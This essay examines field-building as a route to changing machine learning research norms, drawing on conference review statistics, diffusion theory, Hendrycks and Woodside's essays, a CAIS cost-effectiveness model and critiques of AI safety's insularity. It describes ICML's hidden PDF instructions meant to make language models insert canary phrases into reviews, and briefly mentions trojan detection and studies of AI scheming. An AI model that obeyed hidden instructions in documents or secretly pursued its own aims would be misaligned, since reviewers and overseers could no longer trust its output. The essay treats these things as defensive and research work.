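# Field-building as a route to changing machine learning research norms

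## How machine learning research sets and changes its norms

Field-building enlarges or shapes a research community through work other than research, such as running courses and workshops, offering prizes, funding students and advising people on careers. Much of the field-building in AI safety is meant to produce more specialists. A more ambitious version tries to change what ordinary practitioners, the machine learning researchers and engineers who do not specialise in safety, treat as normal practice. Its supporters point to two ideas that spread from a few specialists to the wider field. One is adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep working correctly on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. The other is algorithmic fairness, the study and reduction of unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people.

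AI safety has no agreed boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, including bias and privacy harms as well as catastrophe. It also finds that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. Any estimate of how far safety norms have spread depends on which definition is used. If fairness counts as safety, the norms have already spread to some extent, and excluding it makes the estimate much lower.

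### Conferences, papers and companies

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three most prestigious general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each is held once a year. Publishing at one of them helps a researcher earn a doctorate or get a job, much as publishing in a journal does in other sciences.

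The first NeurIPS, in 1987, had 90 papers, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, of which the conference accepted 5,290. ICLR's fact sheet (2026) shows that its submissions rose from 11,603 to 19,525 in one year. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 submissions and more than 20,000 in-person attendees, up from 2,429 attendees in 2017.

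Volunteers decide which papers NeurIPS accepts, following the procedure in its main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors upload an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text. Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, score it from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, writes a first assessment. The authors reply, the reviewers and area chair discuss the reply, and the area chair settles the decision with a senior area chair. A small team of program chairs oversees them all and runs the selection.

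Growth has strained peer review. NeurIPS has 20,000 reviewers, and its program chairs wrote in 2025 that recruiting on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers and makes decisions noisier. When people try to spread a norm through a review requirement that depends on judgement, reviewers will therefore apply it unevenly.

Most authors post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before or during review. NeurIPS permits this but tells reviewers not to search for the preprint. A company can also release a paper without ever submitting it for review. Acceptance therefore does more for a paper's standing than for its readership.

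The field also relies on shared benchmarks and open-source libraries. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule, which let researchers compare methods. Libraries such as PyTorch supply code that researchers would otherwise have to write for most projects. Doctoral students learn to use these resources from their supervisors and older students, who also teach them much that no course covers, such as which comparisons a reviewer will demand.

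Many of those students then leave for industry. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates joined companies in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. They also found that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. *NeurIPS 2026*, from the trade outlet FrenchWeb, describes the conference as a once specialised academic circle that has become a meeting place for cloud companies, start-ups and investors. So the people who write conference rules and textbooks often work separately from those who train the most capable systems.

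### What counts as a norm

A research norm is a practice that members of a field expect of one another and notice when it is missing. One example is the ablation study, in which authors remove one component of their method at a time and rerun the experiment to find out which component produces the gain. Authors include ablations largely because reviewers will ask for them otherwise. The NeurIPS handbook uses an ablation as its example when it advises reviewers on how to request extra experiments.

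Unlike a norm, a rule is written down by somebody with authority, who attaches a consequence to it. A rule can exist where the norm does not, as it did at ICML in 2026. Researchers were split on whether reviewers should use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) to write their reviews, so the conference set up one policy that banned such use and another that allowed limited help. It put nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They hid instructions in each submitted PDF that a person would not see but a language model would read, telling the model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban but used a model anyway, in 795 reviews, and rejected 497 papers as a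 penalty.

The trap was easy to evade and caught mainly people who pasted a model's output straight into the form, so the true number of violations could be well above 795. Even the known cases show that an explicit promise and a severe penalty were not enough to make all reviewers comply. The conferences also disagree about what reviewers should do. ICLR allows them to use language models if they disclose it. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which each reviewer may use a model supplied by the conference on some papers and no model on others. With three different rules for the same act in the same year, it is hard to say that the field has a norm on using models in review.

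Norms also differ from beliefs and tools. A researcher can believe that safety matters enormously without expecting colleagues to do anything about it. A library that automatically corrects a mistake changes what programmers do, whether or not they have an opinion about the mistake. Norm diffusion, the spread of a norm from its first promoters to the rest of a field, requires a change in what people expect of each other.

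### Channels of influence

Lecturers, authors and independent training organisations use courses and textbooks to reach students and engineers who are changing fields. A lecturer can use grades to enforce an idea only until the course ends, after which the student's supervisor or employer sets the expectations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) observes that junior researchers tend to copy senior ones, and therefore asks senior researchers to guide them in research ethics. Teaching also tends to follow research. For its 2026 education track, NeurIPS (2026) invited proposals to teach ideas that had already underpinned a large set of papers at leading conferences within the past year. Techniques for alignment (making a model pursue what its designers intend) therefore qualify only if many recent papers already build on them.

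**Conference requirements** reach every submitting author at once. Program chairs can desk-reject a paper, meaning they reject it without judging its scientific merit. ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 submissions for breaking procedural or content rules. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warn in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that one abusive submission may lead to the rejection of every other paper submitted by any of its authors, including a group leader who knew nothing about the abuse. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML also keeps offenders' names and may share them with other conferences that ask.

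Those penalties protect the review process. Requirements about the effects of research on society have weaker backing. NeurIPS authors must complete a checklist that covers reproducibility, ethics and societal impact, but under the handbook's guidance to reviewers, answering "no" to an item is typically not grounds for rejection. Authors who breach the NeurIPS code of ethics can in principle lose their publication. But under most of the code's provisions on social harm, researchers need only "consider" a risk, and it is difficult to prove that they didn't. Reviewers may refer a paper to ethics reviewers, of whom NeurIPS (2025) had 641, compared with 21,921 technical reviewers. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper, but only the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. The best-known experiment of this kind is the broader impact statement, a section on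 the work's possible effects on society. NeurIPS made it compulsory in 2020 but no longer requires a separate section.

Conference rules can also be short-lived. ICML has new program chairs for 2027, and *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) already announces changes. Conferences also can't regulate work that nobody submits to them.

The makers of a benchmark influence anyone looking for a result to report. Once most papers in an area give a score on the same test, rivals and reviewers enforce its use, because a paper without a score looks evasive. The money and attention that come with prizes also attract people, but the effect weakens when the money runs out. NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page lists calls for both evaluations and competitions, so the organisers of a new test can seek the conference's endorsement directly. Workshops, which are short single-topic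 meetings held alongside the main programme, give newer subjects a way in, though places are scarce. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, after asking reviewers to consider potential impact and the quality of organisers and speakers as well as scientific merit.

**Tools.** The maintainers of a software library influence everyone who installs it through its default settings. They don't need penalties, because changing a default takes effort and most users never try. NeurIPS does something similar on a small scale by putting its checklist in the document template that every author has to use.

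### Two accounts of how practices spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers gave the standard account of adoption in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). The share of people who have adopted a new practice usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. Rogers divided adopters by when they join. The first 2.5 per cent are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent early adopters, the next 34 per cent the early majority, the next 34 per cent the late majority, and the last 16 per cent laggards.

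The simplest equation that yields such a curve is dF/dt = rF(1 − F), where F is the share who have adopted and r sets the pace. New adoptions come from contact between people who have adopted and people who have not, so there are few when either group is small. Under this equation, the climb from 1 to 10 per cent takes slightly longer than the climb from 10 to 50 per cent. Years of low adoption can therefore mean either that a practice is still on course or that it has stalled.

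One of Rogers's main examples was a study of hybrid seed corn that Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published in 1943. They interviewed 259 farmers in Iowa, all but two of whom had adopted the seed between 1928 and 1941. Farmers typically heard of it first from salesmen, but neighbours did most of the persuading, and farmers adopted it on average about nine years after hearing of it. Hybrid corn yielded roughly a fifth more per acre, and the farmer who planted it kept the gain. Safety practices often lack that advantage, since the researcher bears the burden and any benefit goes to other people later. Rogers used the term "preventive innovations" for practices that people adopt now to make some future harm less likely, and found that they spread slowly.

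The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink focused more on expectations than on adoption. Their 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes three stages that a norm goes through among states. In the first, emergence, committed individuals called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others, usually with an organisation's support. If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which more states join because they want their peers' approval and fear looking backward. In the last stage, internalisation, people comply out of habit and mostly stop debating the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of states, but added that some states matter more than others. In the campaign against landmines, about 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that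 December.

The one-third figure is not a sound guide for machine learning, which has three dominant conferences and a handful of companies at its frontier. The stages fit better. At ICLR 2018, the computer scientist Joelle Pineau launched a challenge that invited researchers to reproduce published results. It was a small community experiment then, and NeurIPS (2026) has now made it an official track. Finnemore and Sikkink also expect people to internalise norms partly through professional training, which is the hope behind teaching safety in ordinary machine learning courses.

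Rogers's farmers adopted corn because it was profitable, so the number of adopters was good evidence of what they thought of it. But during a cascade people comply to keep their standing, and visible compliance can rise quickly while their private views and daily work stay the same. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute feared that impact statements could in this way become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research.

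### Four steps from awareness to practice

The claim that a safety idea "has spread" among researchers can mean any of four things, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Researchers have heard of the idea.
2. They say it matters.
3. They publish on it.
4. The systems they build are different.

Success at one step does not prove success at the next. The Iowa farmers knew about hybrid corn for years before they planted it. The ICML reviewers agreed in writing to a ban, and hundreds broke it. Publication is a stronger sign than agreement because a paper takes months of work, but researchers also write papers because a benchmark is convenient or a topic is in fashion. The reproducibility track now gives reproduction work an official place at a conference, but finding out whether published results have become more reliable would require rerunning a sample of old and new experiments and comparing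 the results.

The widest gap is between publishing a safety method and using it in commercial models. The people who publish these methods are often not the people who train commercial models, and a technique that works on a small academic model may cost too much at full scale or reduce capabilities (general performance on tasks). Research can also change practice without persuading developers, as when a new default in a software library alters thousands of systems whose developers never heard of the problem.

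Evidence is scarcer for items higher on the list. Surveys can show what researchers have heard of and what they say, and anyone can count papers. Frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, keep much of their training process private, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' own documents and on tests of the finished product. Even a clear change in a product doesn't establish what caused it. If a company hardens its model against attack after customers complain, its engineers may still hold the same norms as before.

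## The case for changing the norms of the whole research community

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made one of the fullest cases for this kind of field-building in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of essays from 2022. Hendrycks was then finishing a doctorate in machine learning at Berkeley and went on to lead the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). They found little in existing AI safety research that an ordinary practitioner could join. The older work was mathematical and its problems were still not clearly defined, while newer work at companies dealt with real neural networks but often made them more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted problems that a large research community could work on with its usual methods. They also thought that the community's attitude to safety would itself affect how safe future systems were.

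### Accidents and safety culture

Hendrycks and Woodside take their view of accidents from safety engineering. They prefer to ask which background conditions made a failure likely, rather than trace it back along a chain of events to a root cause, as older methods do. In a complicated system, many conditions interact and no single one explains the result. They compare such conditions to smoking. Nobody can prove that cigarettes caused a particular cancer, but quitting is still a good way to avoid cancer. Their list includes pressure to deliver quickly, competition, the safety team's budget, the cost of adding a safety feature, and false alarms that teach staff to ignore warnings. It also includes safety culture, which they define as the general attitude towards safety within an organisation or field.

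The US National Academies describe safety culture as the priority an organisation gives to safety, as seen in its assumptions, values and practices. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), people in a strong safety culture treat safety as a key objective of their work rather than a constraint, and can raise problems without fear of retribution. The paper cites the Challenger space shuttle disaster as an example of a weak safety culture, in which the wish to keep up the pace of launches overrode safety concerns.

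Hendrycks and Woodside rank safety culture above the other conditions on the authority of Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on accident prevention in many industries. They quote her calling it "the most important" factor to fix. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the same quotation and traces it to a workshop presentation she gave in 2020. In *Designing an Effective SMS* (2025), a tutorial on safety management systems, Leveson draws on 45 years in the subject and observes that some organisations have many accidents while others have few or none.

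That is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured how much each condition contributes. Leveson is also talking about organisations, whose managers can promote and dismiss people, and a research field has no managers. Hendrycks and Woodside, not Leveson, extend the claim from a company's culture to a field's, and much of their case depends on that step. The best reason to accept it is that most people with new AI doctorates join companies and presumably take some of their field's habits with them.

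Interviews with people who build AI systems offer a little evidence on this point. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), interviewees reported that culture could make safety part of everyone's job, and mentioned bonuses for staff who submitted documents describing hazards that later came to light. But one consultant complained that some organisations analyse hazards mainly to placate newer talent. If the consultant is right, new recruits can influence what a company does, but the company may do very little to satisfy them.

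A company can achieve both safety and profit, at least in some industries. The National Academies cite the aluminium producer Alcoa, which achieved a remarkable record on both under Paul O'Neill between 1989 and 2000. O'Neill held that safety should be "a prerequisite", not a priority, because priorities compete with one another.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has argued that "building AI" should include making it safe, just as building bridges includes making sure they stay up. Civil engineers have no separate specialism for bridges that stay up, and they regard a bridge that falls down as bad engineering. If AI researchers thought this way, the norm would need little enforcement, because reviewers would mark down an unsafe system as poor work without consulting an ethics policy. However, civil engineers can calculate the load on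 a bridge, and everyone agrees on what a collapse is. Machine learning researchers have no comparable calculation for most of the failures that worry Russell. His analogy is a good description of the norm he wants, but it leaves open how a field without those calculations could adopt it.

### Problems first, norms last

Hendrycks and Woodside proposed a route to making safety a community norm, with the norm as the last step. They wrote that in 2022 many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes when someone mentioned safety, and that anyone who went straight to existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects, would face social disapproval and might do more harm than good. They thought it unrealistic to establish the norm immediately. Someone first had to show what safety research looked like by defining problems and supplying metrics for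 them. Researchers also needed funding, workshops, prizes and clear tasks that carried little risk for their careers.

Metrics matter to the field because a good one makes small gains visible, which lets many groups each add a little. A good metric also makes a problem attractive to people who are hard to sway with money. Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, all still held academic posts when they could have earned more by working only for companies. They expected such people to respond to interesting problems and to dismiss warnings from anyone who had contributed little to the field, so they advised safety advocates to keep a high ratio of contributions to complaints.

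David Krueger, a machine learning professor who works on risks from advanced AI, has urged safety researchers to publish in mainstream venues. Conference papers can reach ordinary practitioners, who rarely read the forums where much of the early work on AI safety appeared. Practitioners already respect these papers, which have been accepted by anonymous reviewers who may not share their premises. Publishing at conferences also lets students work on safety without giving up an ordinary career.

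Recruiting the whole field carries a risk, because thousands of researchers working on "safety" could speed up AI development if their methods also made models more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to report both how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it improves general performance. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike any it has seen before. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, so a researcher who claims a safety gain should show more improvement than greater accuracy alone would have brought. Reviewers could come to expect the measurement of general performance as they now expect ablations.

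Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted to invest in the community because machine learning techniques quickly become obsolete. By 2022, language-processing methods from before Google released its BERT model in 2018 were almost entirely irrelevant. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that was still useful in 2022, but they could have trained students, some of whom would have become professors with students of their own. Datasets and research cultures also tend to survive when methods change.

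The groundwork might matter most in an emergency. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* borrows an idea from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already lying around. By this argument, regulators could adopt a safety method after an accident even if it seems unnecessary today, provided researchers have already made it simple and reliable.

### Whether the field should diversify

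The third essay argues that the safety community should spread its effort over many approaches, including culture, as an investor holds many assets. A commenter who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) called the analogy mistaken. Investors diversify because they dislike variance and will accept a lower expected return to reduce it. Someone who wants to minimise the probability of a catastrophe has no such reason to accept a worse expected result in exchange for lower variance.

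The commenter would instead allocate people by what each person does best and by whether each extra person adds more or less to an area than the one before. If a safety method helps only once it is fully mature, and maturity is very hard to reach, then putting everyone on the most promising method could be correct. The commenter still favoured some diversity, because work on several approaches reveals which are worth pursuing.

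The objection succeeds against the comparison with finance. But the essay also argues that the factors behind safety multiply, which doesn't depend on that comparison. Suppose the benefit is the quality of safety methods times developers' willingness to use them, and each factor grows in proportion to the effort spent on it. Ten units of effort, split evenly, give 5 × 5 = 25. Splitting them nine to one gives 9, and putting all ten into methods gives 0.

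In practice, companies might already be quite willing to adopt a safety method because customers want it, in which case further work on norms adds less. The argument is strongest for methods that burden developers and that no customer asks for.

### A case for readers who doubt existential risk

Hendrycks had already tried to persuade ordinary practitioners before he wrote the essays. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) laid out a research agenda under four headings: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual events), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and systemic safety (addressing wider hazards such as cyberattacks).

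Hendrycks and colleagues argue for this agenda almost entirely from hazards any engineer would recognise. A self-driving car has to obey a stop sign, but not one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They conclude that competition can lead companies to neglect safety despite market incentives and regulators, and that a strong safety research community would help by making safe designs cheaper.

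They also argue that researchers shouldn't wait. The designers of the early internet gave little thought to security, and decades of patches haven't fully secured it. A 1984 report on aircraft by Frola and Miller for the US Department of Defense estimated that about 75 per cent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. AI companies replace their models far more often than air forces replace planes, so they get more chances to revisit an early decision. The internet is a better parallel, because protocols that everyone depends on are hard to replace, and research habits may be too.

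A reader can accept all this without any opinion about human extinction. This helped the paper avoid the eye-rolling that Hendrycks and Woodside described, and it gave people who disagreed about the distant future a shared list of problems. It also suited the technical work, since a method for detecting hidden behaviour in a model works equally well whatever its inventor believes. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside promised a companion to the paper that would state the existential motives openly. CAIS's introductory course on machine learning safety likewise teaches technical problems that stand on their own and leaves most discussion of existential risk to the end.

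Under this approach, researchers may work on a problem without sharing the motives of the people who chose it. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that such research can drift from its original aim, and they wanted researchers and funders who care about existential risk to keep it relevant.

By late 2022 Hendrycks was also raising existential risk directly. CAIS offered $100,000 in prizes at a NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. In his announcement, posted under the name Dan H, he described it as the first workshop at a top machine learning conference, to his team's knowledge, to discuss such risks explicitly.

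### The value of small changes of direction

Supporters of field-building often argue that it multiplies one person's effort. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff and runs courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken part, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers even if the courses made each of those people only about 10 per cent more likely to join. That calculation covers people who become specialists, whereas a model CAIS published in 2023 covers researchers who stay in ordinary machine learning and change their topics slightly.

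The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is worth a year of work on adversarial robustness by a research scientist of average ability. For each participant, the model adds up a career:

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) k(t) d(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 60 years

Here s is a weight for the person's role and a is their ability. Inside the integral, h is the time they spend on research, r is the relevance of their topic (adversarial robustness counts as 1), p is their productivity relative to its peak, k is the chance that they still work in AI, and d is a discount for research done later. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

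CAIS begins with a simple case in which a programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 average scientists who would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. Afterwards, each devotes 1 per cent of their research to robustness. Ignoring discounts and retirement, each produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the programme yields 60 QARYs.

The full model covers three real events and two grants for comparison. The events were an informal social at NeurIPS, the workshop, and the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest to find behaviour that someone has secretly planted in a machine learning model.

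| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

CAIS assumes that each grant moves a scientist with ten times average ability from irrelevant work to trojans, a topic it weights at 10, so a year of the work is worth about 100 QARYs before later adjustments. Despite these advantages, the social is more cost-effective because it costs only about $15 a head and reaches several hundred people, many of them professors, each of whom CAIS counts as ten scientists.

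If everyone at the social behaved like the scientists in the simple case, the social would yield 180 QARYs. Weighting people by role raises that to 400, and using estimates of what they work on raises it to 2,100. CAIS then accounts for changes in productivity, people leaving AI, and discounting, which together cut the total to 150, about a fourteenth of what it was. The workshop's total falls by a similar factor, from 5,200 to 360.

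Most of the loss in value comes from discounting. CAIS values research 20 per cent less for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work in a growing subfield influences everyone who arrives later. Shorter timelines would raise the rate. At 20 per cent, sixty years of steady work are worth about four and a half years of work today. Discounting barely reduces the value of the scientist's grant, since that work happens right away.

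The result therefore depends on a very small effect that lasts for years across many people. CAIS put the lasting change at roughly 0.05 to 0.1 on the relevance scale. The benefit rises roughly in proportion to that change, so the social would still match the scientist's grant per dollar if its true effect were about 170 times smaller. The workshop would match the grant if its effect were about 19 times smaller, and the contest if its effect were only a little over 2 times smaller.

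Even a margin of 170 is only limited reassurance, because CAIS got the numbers by asking practitioners what they thought participants worked on and how an event had changed it, then adjusting the answers for consistency. It acknowledged that this was "not a robust method" for such an important quantity. It also counted anyone who stayed at the social for more than five minutes as an attendee. One reader who checked the code found that the social was supposed to raise the average relevance of attendees' research by about 25 per cent, which came to roughly half a QARY each. The reader found this surprising and asked for the source of the figure, and also suspected an error because one part of the calculation seemed to use 400 attendees and another about 312.

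The weights for different topics matter just as much. CAIS also modelled a hypothetical $50,000 prize for work on stopping models from seeking power, a topic it weighted at 100, and estimated a benefit of 490 QARYs. It acknowledged that two plausible views about relevance could produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. It offered the model as a starting point for discussion, to support decisions without determining them. It did not conclude that the cheapest programme should replace the others, and socials in particular are hard to scale up.

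Effects this small could also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns that field-builders can put people off, and that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage because they have good alternatives. It thinks such cases are much rarer than successes, but admits that people who stay away are hard to survey. In the CAIS model, one professor whose opinion of safety research worsened at the social would cancel out ten scientists whose opinions improved by the same amount.

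The model also leaves out norms. It counts changes in what participants study but not any change in what they expect of colleagues, so the true benefit could be larger. To replace its guesses about research topics, CAIS suggested comparing participants' research records before and after an event with those of similar researchers who didn't take part.

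## The case that this route is too slow, loses its content or provides cover

The large benefits in the CAIS model come from multiplying a very small change in behaviour by hundreds of researchers. Many people who share CAIS's worries about AI would rather spend the money on specialists or on campaigns for new laws. Some scholars of law and philosophy object instead that talk of ethics helps technology companies avoid regulation.

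### A few companies make the decisions

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, put the requirements in 2025 at more than 100,000 specialised processors, hundreds of millions of dollars of computing and a team of expensive engineers. The companies that can pay for this decide how to train the models and when to release them. A doctoral student who learns to care about safety affects those decisions only after joining one of these companies, gaining influence there and keeping the same views.

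Thane Ruthenis's *Reshaping the AI Industry* takes much from *Pragmatic AI Safety* but favours convincing particular leaders over appealing to the whole industry. Ruthenis argues that a small minority of researchers makes most of the progress, so winning over the leadership of DeepMind and OpenAI would have an outsized effect, and expects leading researchers' views to spread to the rest of the field. A campaign with a precise, short-term aim also succeeds or fails visibly, so its organisers can correct their mistakes, whereas people trying to change a whole field's attitudes get very little such feedback.

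One objection is that field-building takes too long. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Both were explaining why safety researchers avoid academic publishing, not criticizing field-building. But changing a norm takes much longer than publishing a paper, because the norm has to spread through many papers and several cohorts of students.

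Researchers who reason this way tend to work at the companies or at small non-profits. Apollo and Redwood Research do fast safety research without a company's commercial constraints, and METR tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Most such organisations depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The best-known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

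Ruthenis also offers one of the better replies in defence of broad field-building. Suppose someone invents a method that makes models safe but increases the compute needed for training by 10 per cent, or is fiddly to apply. Researchers who don't take the problem seriously may skip the method or apply it carelessly, and their managers can't watch every experiment. Ruthenis also admits that a change of technique could displace the leaders whom campaigners had convinced, as happened to most of the top figures in rule-based AI when machine learning took over.

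Relying on a few sympathetic executives is also risky because they can change their minds, or their companies can change around them. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that there had been room there for research with no commercial use. Transformer reports that from about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read drafts mainly for how they would look, and said that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared.

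### Inside or outside academia

Many safety researchers have already stopped addressing the ordinary machine learning community. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons they gave him for not publishing at its conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, added that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens.

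*The role of academia in AI Safety* explains that the early AI safety community thought universities weren't ready to create the field, so it built independent research centres. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

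The community now has its own training programmes and places to publish. Researchers post results on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and get detailed comments much faster than they would from a conference. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer has to earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

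This arrangement has drawn the opposite complaint, that safety researchers are too cut off from everyone else. Transformer describes funders, researchers and company staff, mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, who work in the same few buildings, live together and date one another, and who may mistake agreement within the group for truth. Academics in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and then "reinvent" existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with ape-language research from fifty years ago, and warned that people who already fear rogue AI are prone to see scheming in ambiguous behaviour.

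People inside the field have made the same criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024, lists excessive insularity among the most common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes.

Insularity also makes norms harder to spread. Krueger warned that some claims made on LessWrong lead established researchers to conclude that its members are very confident but know little. Researchers who think this of a community are unlikely to adopt its standards. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that safety should now become a respected academic field, though it concedes that academia is bureaucratic, credentialist and slow.

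People disagree about how much universities would add. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* points out that universities have many more senior people who can train juniors. A critic replied that those seniors often have little useful to say about safety, and guessed that the effective altruist community does about 70 per cent of the work once each piece is weighted by its value. Nobody can check that figure, and the critic assumed that the community's priorities are right when weighting the work.

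The complaint about insularity is a good reason to seek criticism from people who don't share the community's assumptions, but a weaker reason to seek it at conferences, which have so much trouble finding careful reviewers.

### Ideas that lose detail as they spread

Kerry Vaughan (2017), of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), described another danger in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*. When a movement spreads complicated ideas, its audience usually receives the main message but loses the qualifications that made it sensible. Vaughan calls the accuracy with which a channel transmits a message its fidelity. Forwarding an email delivers an exact copy, whereas whispering a message from player to player in the children's game of telephone garbles it.

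Vaughan's example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. The full argument depends on who would otherwise have taken the job and what each person is best at. Its supporters had set it out in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis, but when they gave interviews about it, newspapers ran headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

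In this model, a channel's fidelity depends on how many ideas it can carry, how much depth it allows, how much feedback the audience can give, and whether the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, and a long private conversation does well.

Spreading an idea with low fidelity can do two kinds of harm. The first is dilution, in which the idea loses its original content as more people take it up. Effective altruists call a cause "high impact" if it is large, neglected and solvable, and if there are strong arguments or evidence for it. Vaughan imagined the phrase coming to mean only that a cause has some evidence and some plausible projects behind it, so that agreeing with effective altruists would commit a person to almost nothing. The second is the loss of potential supporters. Owen Cotton-Barratt's "awareness/inclination"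 model separates how much people know about an idea from how favourably they regard it. A crude version of the idea may quickly win some converts but put off a larger number who would have accepted the full argument later.

Vaughan was "uncertain" whether dilution was a serious worry, and offered no measurements. CEA nevertheless became sceptical of mass media and turned to channels that allow more detail, such as multi-day conferences.

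By this standard, a semester-long course with a good teacher passes on safety ideas fairly faithfully. A line in a conference checklist does so poorly, since the author reads it alone, shortly before a deadline, and can't ask what it is for. Benchmarks pass on the scoring rule exactly, because every laboratory can run the same test, but they don't pass on the reasons for choosing that rule. Researchers may then raise the score just by making models more capable, a problem that later studies have tried to measure.

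Hendrycks and Woodside deliberately leave out detail when they invite people to work on safety problems without sharing the motives behind them. This does little harm to technical tests, which work whatever their users believe, but more to norms that require judgement, such as when to delay a release. Someone who has forgotten the purpose of such a norm can't apply it to a new case.

Spreading an idea faithfully also means reaching fewer people. The headlines about Wall Street probably reached many thousands of times more people than the philosophy paper did, and a norm can't cover a whole field if only the people who attend long conferences hear of it.

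### From "ethics washing" to "safety-washing"

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner (2018) complained that governments and companies had begun to treat ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. He used the term "ethics washing" and cited a May 2018 talk by Chris Marsden. One of Wagner's examples was a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly described the company as ethical. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the panellist blamed the British government for this.

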